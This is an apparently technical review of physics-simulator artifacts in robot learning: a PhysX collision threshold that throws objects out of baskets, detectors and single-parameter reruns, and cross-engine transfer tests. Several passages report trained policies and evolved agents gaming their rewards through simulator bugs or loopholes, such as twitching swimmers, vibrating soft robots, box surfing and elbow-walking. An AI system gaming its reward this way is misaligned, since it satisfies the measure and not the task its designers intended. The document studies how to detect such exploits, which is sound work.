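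- **Gravity.** An object that falls from a height Δz reaches a speed of √(2gΔz), which is 1.4 m/s for a fall of 10 cm. SimuGuard keeps the event only if the object moved more than 1.5 times as fast as its fall would explain.
- **The robot.** If the robot shoves a basket, the bread inside moves too. SimuGuard looks for bodies that touched both the robot and the object, and drops the event if the object moved less than 1.5 times as fast as the fastest of them.

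Five robotics engineers watched clips from the can task without knowing each clip's source. They judged the motion implausible in 37 of 40 flagged clips and in none of 20 comparison clips. The detector did much worse on two other benchmarks, RoboLab and RoboDojo, where a human check confirmed 26% and 30% of the flags.

These rules find only violent artifacts. They would never detect the 1 mm gap under a sliding body in the cone contact model, although a walking policy could exploit that gap more easily than an explosion.

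### Replaying an episode with one change

To test whether an ejection decided the outcome, SimuGuard first has to reproduce the episode exactly. It rebuilds the scene from its random seed and applies the recorded motor commands from the first step. In a check of 96 failed episodes totaling 2.4 million steps, every recorded number matched. Continuing from a state saved just before the ejection does not work. According to NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations*, PhysX carries internal contact data from step to step that it cannot save, so a run resumed while bodies are touching may turn out differently. Zhou and colleagues saw such runs drift by millimeters to centimeters.

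When Zhou and colleagues reran episodes with a parameter changed from the first step, the whole episode took a different course, and even failures without an artifact turned into successes. They therefore applied the change starting 0.1 s before the first artifact. The rerun is identical to the recording up to that moment, so any later difference must come from the change. As a control, they briefly capped the separation speed in 133 episodes without an artifact, and no outcome changed.

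### The threshold in PhysX 5.3.1

In the recordings, PhysX reported the can deep inside the basket wall at the moment of ejection. Across 99 artifacts in the can task, the median reported overlap was 21.5 mm, but the can had moved less than 1 mm during that step. The two bodies were not touching. In the 35 episodes that Zhou and colleagues traced, the pieces involved were a median of 15 mm apart when the step began.

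The error comes from GJK, a standard algorithm for finding the closest points of two convex shapes. It works on the set of all differences between a point of one shape and a point of the other. The distance from the origin to this set equals the gap between the shapes. GJK searches for the point of the set nearest the origin using a simple figure, such as a triangle, whose corners belong to the set. At each iteration, it adds a corner and keeps only the part of the figure nearest the origin.

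A triangle whose corners lie almost on a line causes rounding problems, so the program replaces it with a line segment. PhysX 5.3.1 does this to a triangle abc when

|ab × ac|² ≤ 2⁻²³ ≈ 1.19 × 10⁻⁷,

with lengths in meters. The cross product is twice the triangle's area. For a right triangle with two legs of length L, the left side is L⁴, so the program rejects every such triangle with legs shorter than about 1.9 cm. Many triangles this size are perfectly well shaped, and the small pieces that make up a thin basket wall produce them regularly.

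After rejecting a good triangle, GJK stops early and returns points that are not the closest. The next routine uses those points to choose a face of the wall piece, and it can choose one that points away from the other body. In that case, it reports an overlap equal to the gap plus the thickness of the piece. The solver tries to remove this overlap within one step, and removing 21.5 mm in 4 ms requires a speed of 5.4 m/s. The can's actual velocity changed by a median of 4.36 m/s.

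PhysX 5.4.0 lowered the threshold to 2⁻⁴⁶, which rejects only right triangles with legs shorter than about 0.35 mm. Zhou and colleagues ran PhysX's contact code by itself on recorded positions from 20 false and 4 real contacts. The code reproduced all 24 contacts with the old threshold, but only the 4 real ones, at their full depth, with the new threshold.

They also changed this constant in a copy of the simulator. LingBot-VA then succeeded in 98 of 100 new episodes on five container tasks, compared with 89 in the released version, and the number of episodes with an artifact fell from 12 to none. Its success on 39 other tasks hardly changed, at 719 of 780 episodes compared with 721. This is strong evidence that the threshold causes the ejections, and it gives a standard for judging changes to ordinary parameters.

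### Mass and solver settings

The false contact depends on the shapes and positions of the bodies, not their masses. Mass could still affect what happens when the solver then pushes the bodies apart. The earlier test with the can at 300 positions in its basket isolates this second stage, because nearly all the positions start with a real overlap of similar depth. Zhou and colleagues counted a can as thrown if it reached 1 m/s and moved at least 4 cm.

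| Engine and setting | Thrown (%) | Median speed (m/s) | Median distance (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhysX, RoboTwin's settings | 91 | 8.77 | 155 |
| PhysX, can ten times heavier | 90 | 6.86 | 73 |
| PhysX, more solver iterations | 90 | 16.78 | 200 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 65 | 1.36 | 10 |
| PhysX, separation speed capped at 0.1 m/s | 0 | 0.14 | 3.7 |
| MuJoCo, default time constant of 20 ms | 5 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
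| MuJoCo, time constant of 8 ms | 42 | 1.99 | 3.8 |

Dactyl's randomization multiplied masses by 0.5 to 1.5. Making the can ten times heavier is a far larger change, yet it left the share of thrown cans almost unchanged. The solver applies whatever force is needed to reach a target separation speed. At the median speeds in the table, the heavier can leaves with about six times as much energy as the lighter one.

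Randomizing mass would still vary how far the can flies. This could suppress an exploit that works only when the can lands in one particular spot, because the policy would lose reward in many draws. But a policy that only needed the can to leave the basket would keep its reward in nearly all of them.

Increasing the solver iterations from 10 to 32 for positions and from 1 to 8 for velocities almost doubled the median speed of the throw. NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* recommends both heavier objects and more position iterations for poor contacts. That advice is reasonable when the solver has trouble reaching a solution, but here the solver is acting on an overlap that should not exist. Randomizing the iteration count would therefore change the force of the throw without removing its cause.

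Mass can matter for other artifacts. Zhou and colleagues also ran 13 standard collision scenes in PhysX, MuJoCo and Rigid IPC, a slower simulator that guarantees bodies do not intersect at the end of any step. In one scene, a heavy cube lands on a light one. In PhysX, the cubes overlapped by 32 mm, and then the light cube shot out at 63 m/s. In the other two simulators, no body moved faster than free fall would explain. Correcting the threshold made no difference because the cubes really did overlap. The cubes have very different masses, so sampling more similar masses might well prevent this error.

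Varying positions can also leave an artifact in place. LIBERO, a benchmark that runs on MuJoCo, has 2,000 stored starting states, and in 650 of them objects begin inside the floor or table, up to 37.7 mm deep. The starting states of a scene differ only in the objects' horizontal positions, so they all have the same vertical error. Jakobi warned about this case, where the designer varies many things but not the one that is wrong. The error had little effect on scores because the objects came to rest before the policy acted.

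### Better results without a repair

Changing ordinary parameters looks more effective in the reruns of recorded episodes than in the stress test. The table shows LingBot-VA's results when Zhou and colleagues switched on a single change 0.1 s before the first artifact. A rescued episode is a recorded failure that passes in the rerun. Median speeds also include successful episodes with an artifact.

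| Change | Can task, rescued (of 21) | Can task, median peak speed (m/s) | Stacking three bowls, rescued (of 12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact offset 1 mm instead of 10 mm | 19 | 0.91 | 4 |
| Separation speed capped at 1 m/s | 18 | 1.39 | 7 |
| Object mass raised to 100 g | 14 | 3.72 | 5 |
| More solver iterations | 12 | 11.20 | 4 |

Making the can heavier turned two thirds of the failures into successes, even though it hardly reduced throwing in the stress test. The false contact requires nearly exact positions, so any disturbance in the last 0.1 s may prevent it. Some failures also became successes with the physics unchanged. Zhou and colleagues let LingBot-VA take over from the replay 1 s before the artifact in each of the 21 failures and choose new actions, and it succeeded in 10 of them.

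Making the can heavier also helped when the policy ran freely for whole episodes, raising LingBot-VA's success in the can task from 74.4% to 95.6%. Mass plays no part in the faulty distance calculation, so the added mass must have helped in some other way, perhaps because the can flew less far or moved less when the gripper released it. Higher success after a parameter change is therefore weak evidence that the change reached the source of the artifact.

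The contact offset is closer to the source. NVIDIA's *Domain Randomization for RL* defines it as a small distance from a body's surface at which the engine starts generating contacts. Engineers can randomize it too. Reducing it from 10 mm to 1 mm removed the artifact from 33 of 37 reruns in the can task. In new episodes on all five tasks, which nobody had selected for having an artifact, the number with one fell only from 12 to 6 in 100. NVIDIA usually advises increasing the offset to fix poor contacts, which would probably make this problem worse.

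Even at 0.5 mm, the smallest offset in these reruns, 3 of the 37 episodes still contained an artifact. Using a range of offsets would therefore make the false contact less frequent but not eliminate it. Based on the earlier calculation of average rewards, this could suppress an exploit that needs the false contact every time, but not one that occasionally earns a large bonus from it.

### A different engine or a newer version

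An ensemble that included MuJoCo or Bullet would give less protection if its engineers had stiffened their contacts to match PhysX. In the stress test, MuJoCo with its default settings threw the can far less often than PhysX, which seems to support using several engines, but it lost much of that advantage when its contacts were stiffer. Bullet was similarly sensitive. From an overlap of 20 mm, it pushed the can out at 1.02 m/s with its default error correction and at 10.22 m/s with a stronger one.

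The stress test covers only the removal of real overlaps, though. MuJoCo has its own collision code, without this threshold, so it would not have reported the false overlap. A policy that relied on the ejection would lose it in MuJoCo at any stiffness, and also in PhysX 5.4.0. For this fault, running the policy in a newer version of the same engine would be as good a test as switching engines, with fewer other differences that could cause false alarms.

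Other collision code also has faults. In one LIBERO episode, MuJoCo reported a contact 243 mm deep between a mug and part of a microwave, while its own distance function gave 1.4 mm. The mug shot out of the gripper at 1.57 m/s. RoboDojo runs PhysX on a GPU, which uses different contact code from the CPU version. In one case, PhysX treated a test tube as overlapping the far side of a thin rack wall and threw it out at 4.31 m/s. For two similar ejections, Zhou and colleagues resumed the simulation on a CPU from just before the contact, and the overlap did not occur.

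The faults in RoboDojo and RoboTwin have different origins, but both add the thickness of a thin wall to the reported depth. A behavior that exploits thin walls could in principle still work when moved from one to the other, although the two share neither the threshold nor the code that contains it. Two engines with independent code are less likely to have the same error, but they can still have similar ones.

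Zhou and colleagues found few artifacts on MuJoCo benchmarks, with 2 in 400 LIBERO episodes and 5 in 300 episodes of RoboCasa, a set of kitchen tasks. By comparison, they found 80 in LingBot-VA's 2,060 RoboTwin episodes. These figures can't be used to rank the engines, because the tasks, objects and policies also differ.

### Why capping the separation speed lowered success

Capping separation speed is the standard remedy for violent ejections. According to NVIDIA's *Best Practices Guide* for PhysX, bodies that start out overlapping may explode because the engine tries to separate them in one step, and a lower speed limit prevents this. The cap prevented most ejections, but as described earlier, success could fall sharply when it stayed on for whole episodes. The next table compares results under a constant cap of 1 m/s with those from the repaired engine.

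| Policy and task | As released | Speed capped throughout | Threshold repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA, can in basket | 67 of 90 | 81 of 90 | 20 of 20 |
| LingBot-VA, object in basket | 18 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| LingBot-VA, bread in basket | 19 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| HyVLA, can in basket | 16 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| HyVLA, object in basket | 19 of 20 | 10 of 22 | 18 of 20 |
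| HyVLA, bread in basket | 20 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The two policies probably had not come to depend on violent separation. Both kept nearly all of their success in the repaired engine, which removes the false contact without slowing any other separation. The cap itself must have caused most of the drop.

Zhou and colleagues say only that keeping a cap on for a whole episode changes the task, and they do not identify the contacts involved. At 1 m/s, the engine can remove at most 4 mm of overlap in a 4 ms step, so deeper overlap lasts more than one step. This may let an object sink into the gripper's fingers or the basket's rim. According to the documentation for a similar setting in the Unity game engine, *Physics.defaultMaxDepenetrationVelocity*, colliding bodies may fail to separate if the value is too small. This supports the explanation, but nobody has tested it on these tasks.

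Randomizing the cap would cause the same problem, because low values remove the ejections but also make some legitimate behaviors fail. Training could then eliminate a sound grasp along with any exploit. A removal test that kept the cap on throughout would have wrongly identified these two policies as exploiting the simulator.

### Harm to policies, and no learned exploits

When Zhou and colleagues applied the brief cap to the LingBot-VA container-task episodes that contained an artifact, 21 of the 40 failures became successes and 10 of the 19 successes became failures. In the original runs of those 10, the policy may have seen the can fly out and picked it up again. The recorded recovery actions would not fit a rerun where the can never left, so the lost successes are not clear evidence that the artifact had helped.

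RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which are programs that receive the exact positions of all objects and learn nothing, failed in the same way. On the can task, demonstrations failed in 22 starting scenes, 16 of which contained an artifact. With the cap switched on just before the artifact, 13 of the 16 passed. Ejections can therefore happen to any controller that places an object near a thin wall, whether or not it has learned anything about the simulator.

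The experiments show which changes remove an artifact, but they do not show a policy learning to use one. Zhou and colleagues distinguish their work on evaluation from studies of reinforcement learning agents that exploit simulator bugs during training. Measuring a suppression share would require training policies in the faulty engine, with and without randomization, on a task where ejection earns reward, and then running them with the repaired threshold.

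### Rankings on a real robot

Removing the artifact brought simulated results closer to real ones. Zhou and colleagues compared five models on the five simulated tasks and on a real two-armed robot, a Piper-X. For the robot, they trained each model further on 100 real demonstrations per task, then tested it ten times on each of three tasks.

| Model | Released engine (of 100) | Repaired engine (of 100) | Real robot (of 30) |
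|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 89 | 98 | 24 |
| InternVLA-A1 | 86 | 98 | 23 |
| LingBot-VLA | 82 | 95 | 21 |
| HyVLA | 90 | 94 | 20 |
| StarVLA | 60 | 71 | 10 |

The released engine ranked HyVLA first, although it came fourth on the robot. The repaired engine's ranking matched the robot's except for a tie for first place, and the rank correlation with the robot results rose from 0.40 to 0.97.

But the differences between the top four models are small. Zhou and colleagues later ran HyVLA for 200 more episodes in the repaired engine, and it succeeded in 196. Adding these to the first 100 gives a success rate of 96.7%, which would put it ahead of LingBot-VLA and lower the correlation to about 0.87. On RoboDojo, correcting for artifacts did not change the order of eight models, and the correlation with their real success rates stayed at 0.81. The repair may have made RoboTwin a better predictor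 of performance on a robot, but we can't tell from these rankings whether any model relied on the fault.

### Objects stuck to an open gripper

The audit of RoboLab found that objects sometimes stayed attached to the gripper after it had opened. In one clip, a drill hung from a single finger beyond the edge of the table. This artifact looks easier to exploit than an ejection. A policy could learn to carry objects this way without a proper grasp, and the motion would be slow enough for the original detector to miss.

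Zhou and colleagues wrote a separate rule for these cases. It flags an episode if, half a second after the gripper opens, the object touches only the fingers and then moves at least 10 cm with them within 2 s. The rule flagged 179 of 4,800 episodes from two policies. The ejection detector had also flagged only 45 of those 179. In 10 of 20 clips checked by eye, the object stuck to the gripper or passed through it.

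Only 5 of the 179 flagged episodes (3%) succeeded, compared with 18% of all episodes. Most tasks end with the robot putting something down, so an object that will not come loose is usually a handicap. Zhou and colleagues have not repaired this error, and no one has tested whether a policy trained on a task that rewards only lifting would learn to exploit it.

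## Whether failure in another engine shows an exploit

Zhou and colleagues traced the ejections to one threshold by changing only that number in PhysX. A cross-engine test changes the collision code, contact solver, integrator and default settings all at once, and often the software that passes observations to the policy. When a policy fails in the new engine, any of these changes could be responsible. Supporters of using several engines tend to see such failures as a sign that the policy overfitted to one simulator's errors. Roboticists who credit modelling would expect most of the failures to come from ordinary mismatches between the engines.

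A failure in a second engine is stronger evidence of an exploit when sound policies rarely fail there. Let s be the share of exploit-dependent policies that fail in the second engine, and f the share of sound policies that fail there. By Bayes' rule, a failure multiplies the odds that a policy depends on an exploit by s/f. Suppose one policy in ten depends on an exploit and s is 0.8. If f is 0.05, the probability that a failed policy depends on an exploit rises from 10% to 64%. If f is also 0.8, the probability stays at 10%.

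### Failures without ground contact

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained policies for five standard control tasks in one simulator and tested them in others. For each combination of task, algorithm and simulator, they trained 100 policies with different random seeds, then ran each policy 100 times in every version of the task.

The simplest task is the cartpole, in which a cart moves back and forth to balance a pole hinged on top of it. It exists in Bullet, ODE and OpenAI Gym, whose version uses hand-written equations of motion instead of a physics engine. The table shows average scores out of 200 for PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

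| Trained in | Tested in Bullet | Tested in Gym | Tested in ODE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullet | 194.8 | 25.5 | 13.3 |
| Gym | 18.1 | 193.2 | 75.6 |
| ODE | 22.5 | 118.0 | 195.0 |

Balancing a pole involves no ground contact that a policy could exploit. The policies trained in Gym are the clearest case. Their training simulator had no contact solver, yet they scored 18 in Bullet. They could have relied on an error in the time integration, but a difference between the two versions of the task is a simpler explanation. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro used existing versions of each task and do not report matching their masses, motor strengths or time steps. They think the most likely cause is differences in how the versions implement the dynamics, but they did not isolate one.

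A short calculation shows how a sound policy can fail in this way. Let θ be the angle by which the pole leans from vertical, L its length, g the acceleration of gravity and a the acceleration of the cart. For a small lean and a pole with all its weight at the tip,

L·θ̈ = g·θ − a.

Suppose the policy has learned the rule a = K·θ + D·θ̇, which moves the cart toward the side where the pole is falling. Then

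L·θ̈ + D·θ̇ + (K − g)·θ = 0,

and the pole returns to vertical only if D is positive and K is greater than g, or 9.8 m/s². A policy with K = 15 balances the pole comfortably. If the cart in another engine is heavier and accelerates only 60% as much for the same command, the effective K is 9 and the pole falls.

The reverse transfer can succeed. A policy trained with the heavier cart has to command more acceleration and might learn K = 25. Its effective K is then 15 with the heavy cart and 25 with the light one, which is enough for both. So transfer that works in only one direction doesn't show that policies trained in either engine are exploiting it.

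This matters for the other tasks, where policies trained in MuJoCo usually transferred to Bullet much better than policies trained in Bullet did to MuJoCo. DDPG, TD3 and SAC are other learning algorithms.

| Task and algorithm | Bullet to Bullet | Bullet to MuJoCo | MuJoCo to MuJoCo | MuJoCo to Bullet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart, DDPG | 175 | 6 | 17 | 105 |
| Pendulum on a cart, TD3 | 182 | 2 | 199 | 112 |
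| Pendulum on a cart, SAC | 153 | 2 | 199 | 130 |
| Double pendulum, DDPG | 1488 | 112 | 1762 | 401 |
| Double pendulum, PPO | 1855 | 95 | 1709 | 1141 |
| Ant, TD3 | 2012 | −1407 | 600 | 345 |
| Ant, SAC | 956 | −155 | 138 | 448 |

Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro conclude that MuJoCo is the best engine to transfer from. Policies trained in Bullet may have relied on its errors, but a mismatch in motor strength would produce the same pattern, and the pendulum tasks again involve no ground contact.

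The Ant, a four-legged walker, does touch the ground, but its two versions also differ in what the policy observes. Most of the observations in the Bullet version are placeholders. If a placeholder is always zero, training never adjusts the network weights attached to it, because each adjustment is proportional to the input. In MuJoCo, those inputs receive real measurements, but their weights still have their random starting values. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro expected poor transfer from Bullet for this reason.

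Some policies scored higher in a different engine from the one they were trained in. DDPG policies trained on the MuJoCo pendulum averaged 17 in MuJoCo and 105 in Bullet, and SAC policies trained on the MuJoCo Ant averaged 138 and 448. A test that checks only for a drop in score would pass all of these policies, although they had barely learned their tasks. On a fifth task, the two-legged Half Cheetah, average scores were negative even in the training engine, so the policies had little skill to lose.

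### Policies that passed

In more recent tests, policies have transferred between engines much better. In *UniLab*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2026) present a training system that can use either MuJoCoUni, which runs many copies of MuJoCo in parallel, or MotrixSim. For each of four tasks on the Unitree G1 humanoid, they took one policy trained in each engine and ran each policy unchanged for 100 episodes in both engines. An episode counted as a success unless it ended early, for example because the robot fell.

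| Task | Trained in | Success in own engine (%) | Success in other engine (%) | Joint position error, own and other engine (mm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | MuJoCoUni | 100 | 100 | Not applicable |
| Walking | MotrixSim | 100 | 100 | Not applicable |
| Dance | MuJoCoUni | 100 | 100 | 19.7 and 20.4 |
| Dance | MotrixSim | 100 | 100 | 21.7 and 21.9 |
| Shuttle run | MuJoCoUni | 97 | 91 | 51.9 and 53.2 |
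| Shuttle run | MotrixSim | 100 | 92 | 51.5 and 56.8 |
| Wall flip | MuJoCoUni | 100 | 100 | 43.1 and 62.0 |
| Wall flip | MotrixSim | 100 | 100 | 44.7 and 59.6 |

Success fell only on the shuttle run. The drop from 100 to 92 is larger than chance variation between episodes usually produces, while the drop from 97 to 91 could easily be chance. A pass-or-fail result would miss the change on the wall flip, where every episode succeeded but the error in joint positions was 44% larger in the other engine for one policy and 33% larger for the other.

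MuJoCo and MotrixSim both represent a robot by its joint angles rather than by the separate position of each part. MotrixSim's developers also describe it as highly compatible with MuJoCo's file format for robot models, which makes it easier to simulate the same robot in both engines. However, MotrixSim has its own constraint model and solver. The test therefore changed how the simulator computed contact while keeping much of the rest the same, as a test for exploits should.

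Randomization can't explain every pass, because the dance policies trained with noisy sensors but without pushes or random changes to masses, gravity or motor gains. The results suggest sound policies rarely fail when the engines share a robot model and the software around them. They don't show whether any policy used an exploit. The policies for dancing, running and flipping earned reward for following a recorded motion, which leaves little room for an exploit.

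The evidence from fall recovery is weaker. In *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains*, Lu, Dong and colleagues (2024) used Isaac Gym to train the four-legged Unitree Go1 robot to get up from its back. They ran the policy without retraining in Gazebo, a simulator that supports several physics engines. They report no decline in performance, even on unfamiliar ground whose height varied by 25 cm up or down. But they give no success rates for Gazebo and do not name the engine. Success in Isaac Gym ranged from 98% on slopes to 60% on narrow raised beams, so "no decline" could describe very different success rates.

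Lu and colleagues used wide randomization, varying the mass of the robot's trunk from 4 to 28 kg and that of each thigh from 0.4 to 4 kg, partly so that the policy would also work on other robots. Their published ranges do not include friction. The reward also penalized high torques, rapid joint acceleration and abrupt changes in the policy's commands. Any of these choices could have helped the policy work in Gazebo, but the study included no comparison without them.

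Passing in a second engine also does little to rule out exploitation of the reward, as opposed to the simulator. When Lu and colleagues gave too much reward for keeping the feet on the ground, the robot settled into a "frog squat" instead of standing up. That posture earns the reward through ordinary mechanics, so it should work in any reasonably accurate engine.

### Four causes of failure

A default setting can cause a policy to fail in another engine. In *SKooP*, D'Elia, Zhan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-legged robot, the CyberDog 2, to stand up and walk on its hind legs in Isaac Gym, then tested the policies in MuJoCo. By default, Isaac Gym sets rotor inertia, the resistance of a motor's spinning parts to changes in speed, to zero. The test failed when rotor inertia was zero in MuJoCo, but none of the reported runs failed when it was 0.002 or 0.005 kg·m².

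D'Elia and colleagues do not explain the failure, but numerical instability is one possibility. If the engine computes the joint controller's damping torque, −k_d·q̇, from the old joint speed q̇, one time step h multiplies that speed by

1 − k_d·h/I,

where I is the inertia at the joint. Take k_d = 1 N·m·s/rad, h = 2 ms and a light lower leg with I = 0.0008 kg·m². The factor is −1.5, so the joint reverses direction at every step and moves faster each time. With 0.005 kg·m² of rotor inertia added, the factor is about 0.66 and the motion dies down. Under these conditions any controller with that damping would fail, whether or not it had learned an exploit.

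In this case, using the same rotor inertia value in both simulators caused the failure, and a different, more realistic value prevented it. Even after the change, the squared error in turning speed was 1.8 to 3.2 times as large in MuJoCo as in Isaac Gym, although the error in linear speed was smaller. D'Elia and colleagues had randomized friction, mass and pushes during training, but not rotor inertia.

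Differences in the interface between the policy and the simulator can also cause failures, as with the Ant's placeholders. UniLab's walking task has two more differences that could do this. A policy output of 1 moves a joint's target by 0.25 rad in MuJoCoUni and by 0.5 rad in MotrixSim. If an engineer moved a policy from one to the other without its scale, every command would be half or twice as large as intended. The robot may also lean 25 degrees before the episode ends in one version and 35 in the other, so the same motion with a 30-degree lean would fail in one and continue in the other. Mismatches like these may also explain why PolySim's policies often failed when moved between two simulators that both use PhysX.

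In *PhySA*, Fu, He and colleagues (2026) describe a similar error from moving their training method to a new robot. Their reward included a bonus for keeping the torso at least 1.1 m above the ground. They copied this threshold to the Unitree G1, whose torso is only 0.793 m high when it stands, so the robot could never earn the bonus and lost 10 points at every step instead. After they corrected the threshold, the robot earned the bonus 94.1% of the time, but the method still produced no significant improvement on the G1.

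The main result of Fu and colleagues illustrates a third cause, chance differences between training runs. Their method is meant to make a simulated humanoid move more smoothly. In a single long training run in MuJoCo, it reduced joint acceleration by 59.5% compared with an earlier method. In IsaacLab, the reduction was at most 2.2% and not statistically significant. From these two results, the benefit appears to depend on MuJoCo's physics.

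But when Fu and colleagues repeated the training in MuJoCo with three seeds, the reduction was only 7.2% and also not significant. Most of the apparent loss between engines also appeared between runs in the same engine. Three seeds are too few to rule out a real benefit in MuJoCo, but there is no longer a large effect there whose disappearance in the other engine needs explaining.

They attribute the gap between engines mainly to time integration. As evidence, they trained policies in MuJoCo with a physics step of 1/60 s, several times longer than usual, and joint acceleration rose almost fivefold. Measured joint acceleration therefore depends strongly on the time step, because a longer step leaves sudden contact forces unsmoothed. A score based on acceleration can change between engines simply because they use different steps, so this result does not show that the smoother gait depended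 on an artifact.

The random seed also affects how well a policy transfers. More than 95% of the TD3 policies that Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro trained on the MuJoCo pendulum earned the full score of 200 in MuJoCo. In Bullet, the same policies scored anywhere from about 75 to 200. An engineer who tested only one policy could have concluded that the training method transfers perfectly or that it transfers badly.

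The remaining cause is that the policy really does depend on a simulator artifact. None of these studies demonstrates this, because none removes a suspected artifact and measures the effect. The shuttle run in UniLab would be a good test case, since the engines share so much else. Researchers could rerun the failed episodes in the original engine from the same starting conditions and find where the motions diverge. If they diverge at a footfall, researchers could change one contact setting at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did in their single-parameter reruns, to test whether the policy needs a response that real ground would not give.

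### MuJoCo as a check before hardware

Many laboratories use a second engine to decide whether a policy is ready for a robot, not to detect exploits. *Humanoid-Gym* (Gu, Wang and Chen, 2024) describes an open-source training system that includes this check. Engineers train a walking policy in Isaac Gym, test it in MuJoCo on flat and uneven ground, and then run it on the robot. Gu and colleagues report that policies put through this procedure walked on two humanoids, 1.2 m and 1.65 m tall, without further training.

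They first adjusted MuJoCo to match the real robot. They commanded a leg to swing in a sine wave in MuJoCo and on the real robot, and found nearly identical joint movements. They also plotted joint angle against joint speed for the left knee and ankle over 5 seconds of walking at 0.5 m/s. In these plots, MuJoCo was closer to the real robot than Isaac Gym was.

Matching MuJoCo's motor behavior to the real robot's makes the check more useful for predicting transfer but less specific to exploits. If Isaac Gym's motor behavior doesn't match the real robot's, a policy trained there can fail in MuJoCo because of that error. An engineer deciding whether to risk a robot wants to catch that failure, but a researcher measuring reliance on false contact needs to exclude it.

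The published evidence consists of plots and successful demonstrations. Gu and colleagues give no success rates and do not describe a policy that failed in MuJoCo, so their results do not show how well the check separates good policies from bad ones. Randomization may also explain much of the success on the robots. During training, the simulator varied friction from 0.1 to 2.0 and delays up to 10 ms, along with payload and motor strength.

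To evaluate the MuJoCo check, researchers would need to run policies on the robot whether or not they passed it. Testing only the policies that pass can reveal bad ones that the check missed, but can't show whether it rejected any good ones. Testing rejected policies could damage a humanoid, which may be why such data are rare.

None of the studies discussed here reports a correlation between scores in a second engine and scores on hardware. Zhou and colleagues came closest by ranking five models, but both of their simulators ran on the same engine, PhysX. Even a high correlation would show only that the test predicts transfer, not that a policy that fails it is exploiting the simulator.

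### Controls for a cross-engine test

Before treating a failure as a sign of an exploit, researchers need to match the two simulations in everything except contact. The rotor inertia example shows that copying settings is not enough, so they should compare motion. They can send the same recorded motor commands to both engines with the robot hanging in the air, as Gu and colleagues did with a swinging leg on the real robot. If the joints move differently, the motors, masses or delays do not match, and contact cannot be the reason. Once the motion in the air agrees, they can repeat the comparison with the feet on the ground to see how much the engines' contact calculations differ.

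The test also needs many independently trained policies. In the cartpole experiment, PPO policies trained in ODE averaged 118 in Gym with a standard deviation of 66. The average of three such policies would have a standard error of 38 points, compared with 6.6 for 100 policies. Running one policy for more episodes does not reduce this uncertainty.

The same limit applies when every policy passes. With n policies, researchers can exclude a failure rate r with 95% confidence only when (1 − r)ⁿ is less than 0.05. They can exclude failure rates above 3% with 100 policies, above 14% with 20, and only above 95% with a single policy, as in each of UniLab's tests.

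Finally, researchers need a control policy known to be free of exploits, because its failures directly measure the false alarm rate. For the cartpole, a hand-written balancing rule like the one above would be enough. If it worked in Gym but dropped the pole in Bullet, the learned policies could have failed in Bullet without relying on an exploit. For a walking robot, the control could be a conventional controller, or a learned policy that still succeeded when researchers removed the suspected artifact from its training engine. It should also move about as fast and forcefully as the policies under test. A slow, cautious gait may pass in engines where an agile gait fails even without an exploit, which would make the false alarm rate look lower than it is.

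## Which exploits were removed, which survived, and in what share

Researchers who discover a simulator exploit usually repair the simulator, which leaves them no reason to test whether randomization or a second simulator would also have stopped the exploit. The documented cases are therefore good evidence about which faults a learning algorithm can use, but much weaker evidence about how well the filters work.

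### Evolved creatures

Many known exploits come from evolutionary computation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) presents 32 anecdotes, several involving faulty physics, chosen from 90 that researchers in the field submitted.

In the early 1990s, Karl Sims evolved creatures made of connected blocks. When he rewarded swimming, some twitched small body parts very fast. His simulator used a simple Euler method that made larger errors when parts moved fast, and the twitching gained energy from those errors, much like the bouncing foot described earlier. When he rewarded jumping, creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, and a fault in the collision code threw them into the air. After Sims repaired these faults, the creatures evolved other ways of moving that obeyed physics.

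Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots built from small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used a longer time step for bodies with fewer cells, on the assumption that these were more stable. Evolution then produced bodies of only a few cells. During the long steps, the lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator pushed them back out, and the robots drifted along by vibrating. This is a contact exploit in the strict sense, because correcting the overlap supplied the energy for the movement. The team increased the damping at the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated the time step.

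In the video game NERO, robots evolve while people play. A bug in the Torque game engine let some of them wiggle up vertical walls. After the developers fixed the bug, the robots walked around the walls. Robert Feldt evolved controllers for the cables that stop aircraft on a carrier. Some created a force too large for the program to store, so the stored value rolled over to zero and the program scored the landing as perfectly gentle.

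Lehman and colleagues report no test of these behaviors with randomized dynamics or in a second engine, but the causes suggest what such tests might have shown. Varying a swimmer's mass would have changed the energy gained from twitching but not eliminated it. The soft robots' exploit needed a long time step, so choosing the step at random, regardless of body size, would have removed the smallest bodies' advantage whenever the step was short. A second engine might have stopped most of these exploits, since each depended on a fault in one program.

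Some famous cases in the collection exploit the reward rather than the simulator. When Sims rewarded speed over the ground, creatures grew tall and fell over. A six-legged robot that had to walk without its feet touching the ground flipped over and walked on its elbows. Both behaviors satisfy the reward through ordinary mechanics, so they should pass any test of the physics.

One grasp is harder to classify. Ecarlat and colleagues disabled a robot arm's gripper so it could not open or close, but their algorithm found a way to grasp a small box by hitting it with the gripper, which forced the fingers open around it. A real gripper might give way like this, or the simulated fingers might have been too easy to push apart. Lehman and colleagues do not identify a fault, and running the movement in another engine would have been an easy first check.

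The collection cannot show how common exploits are, because contributors sent in stories that had surprised them. A gait that is 3% faster because of a soft floor is harder to notice than a creature that flies into the air, and would probably never become an anecdote.

### Box surfing

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo. The hiders built shelters from boxes, and the seekers learned to climb in with ramps. The hiders then dragged the ramps away and locked them in place. After 380 million episodes, the seekers got in again by using a locked ramp to climb onto a box and riding the box to the shelter.

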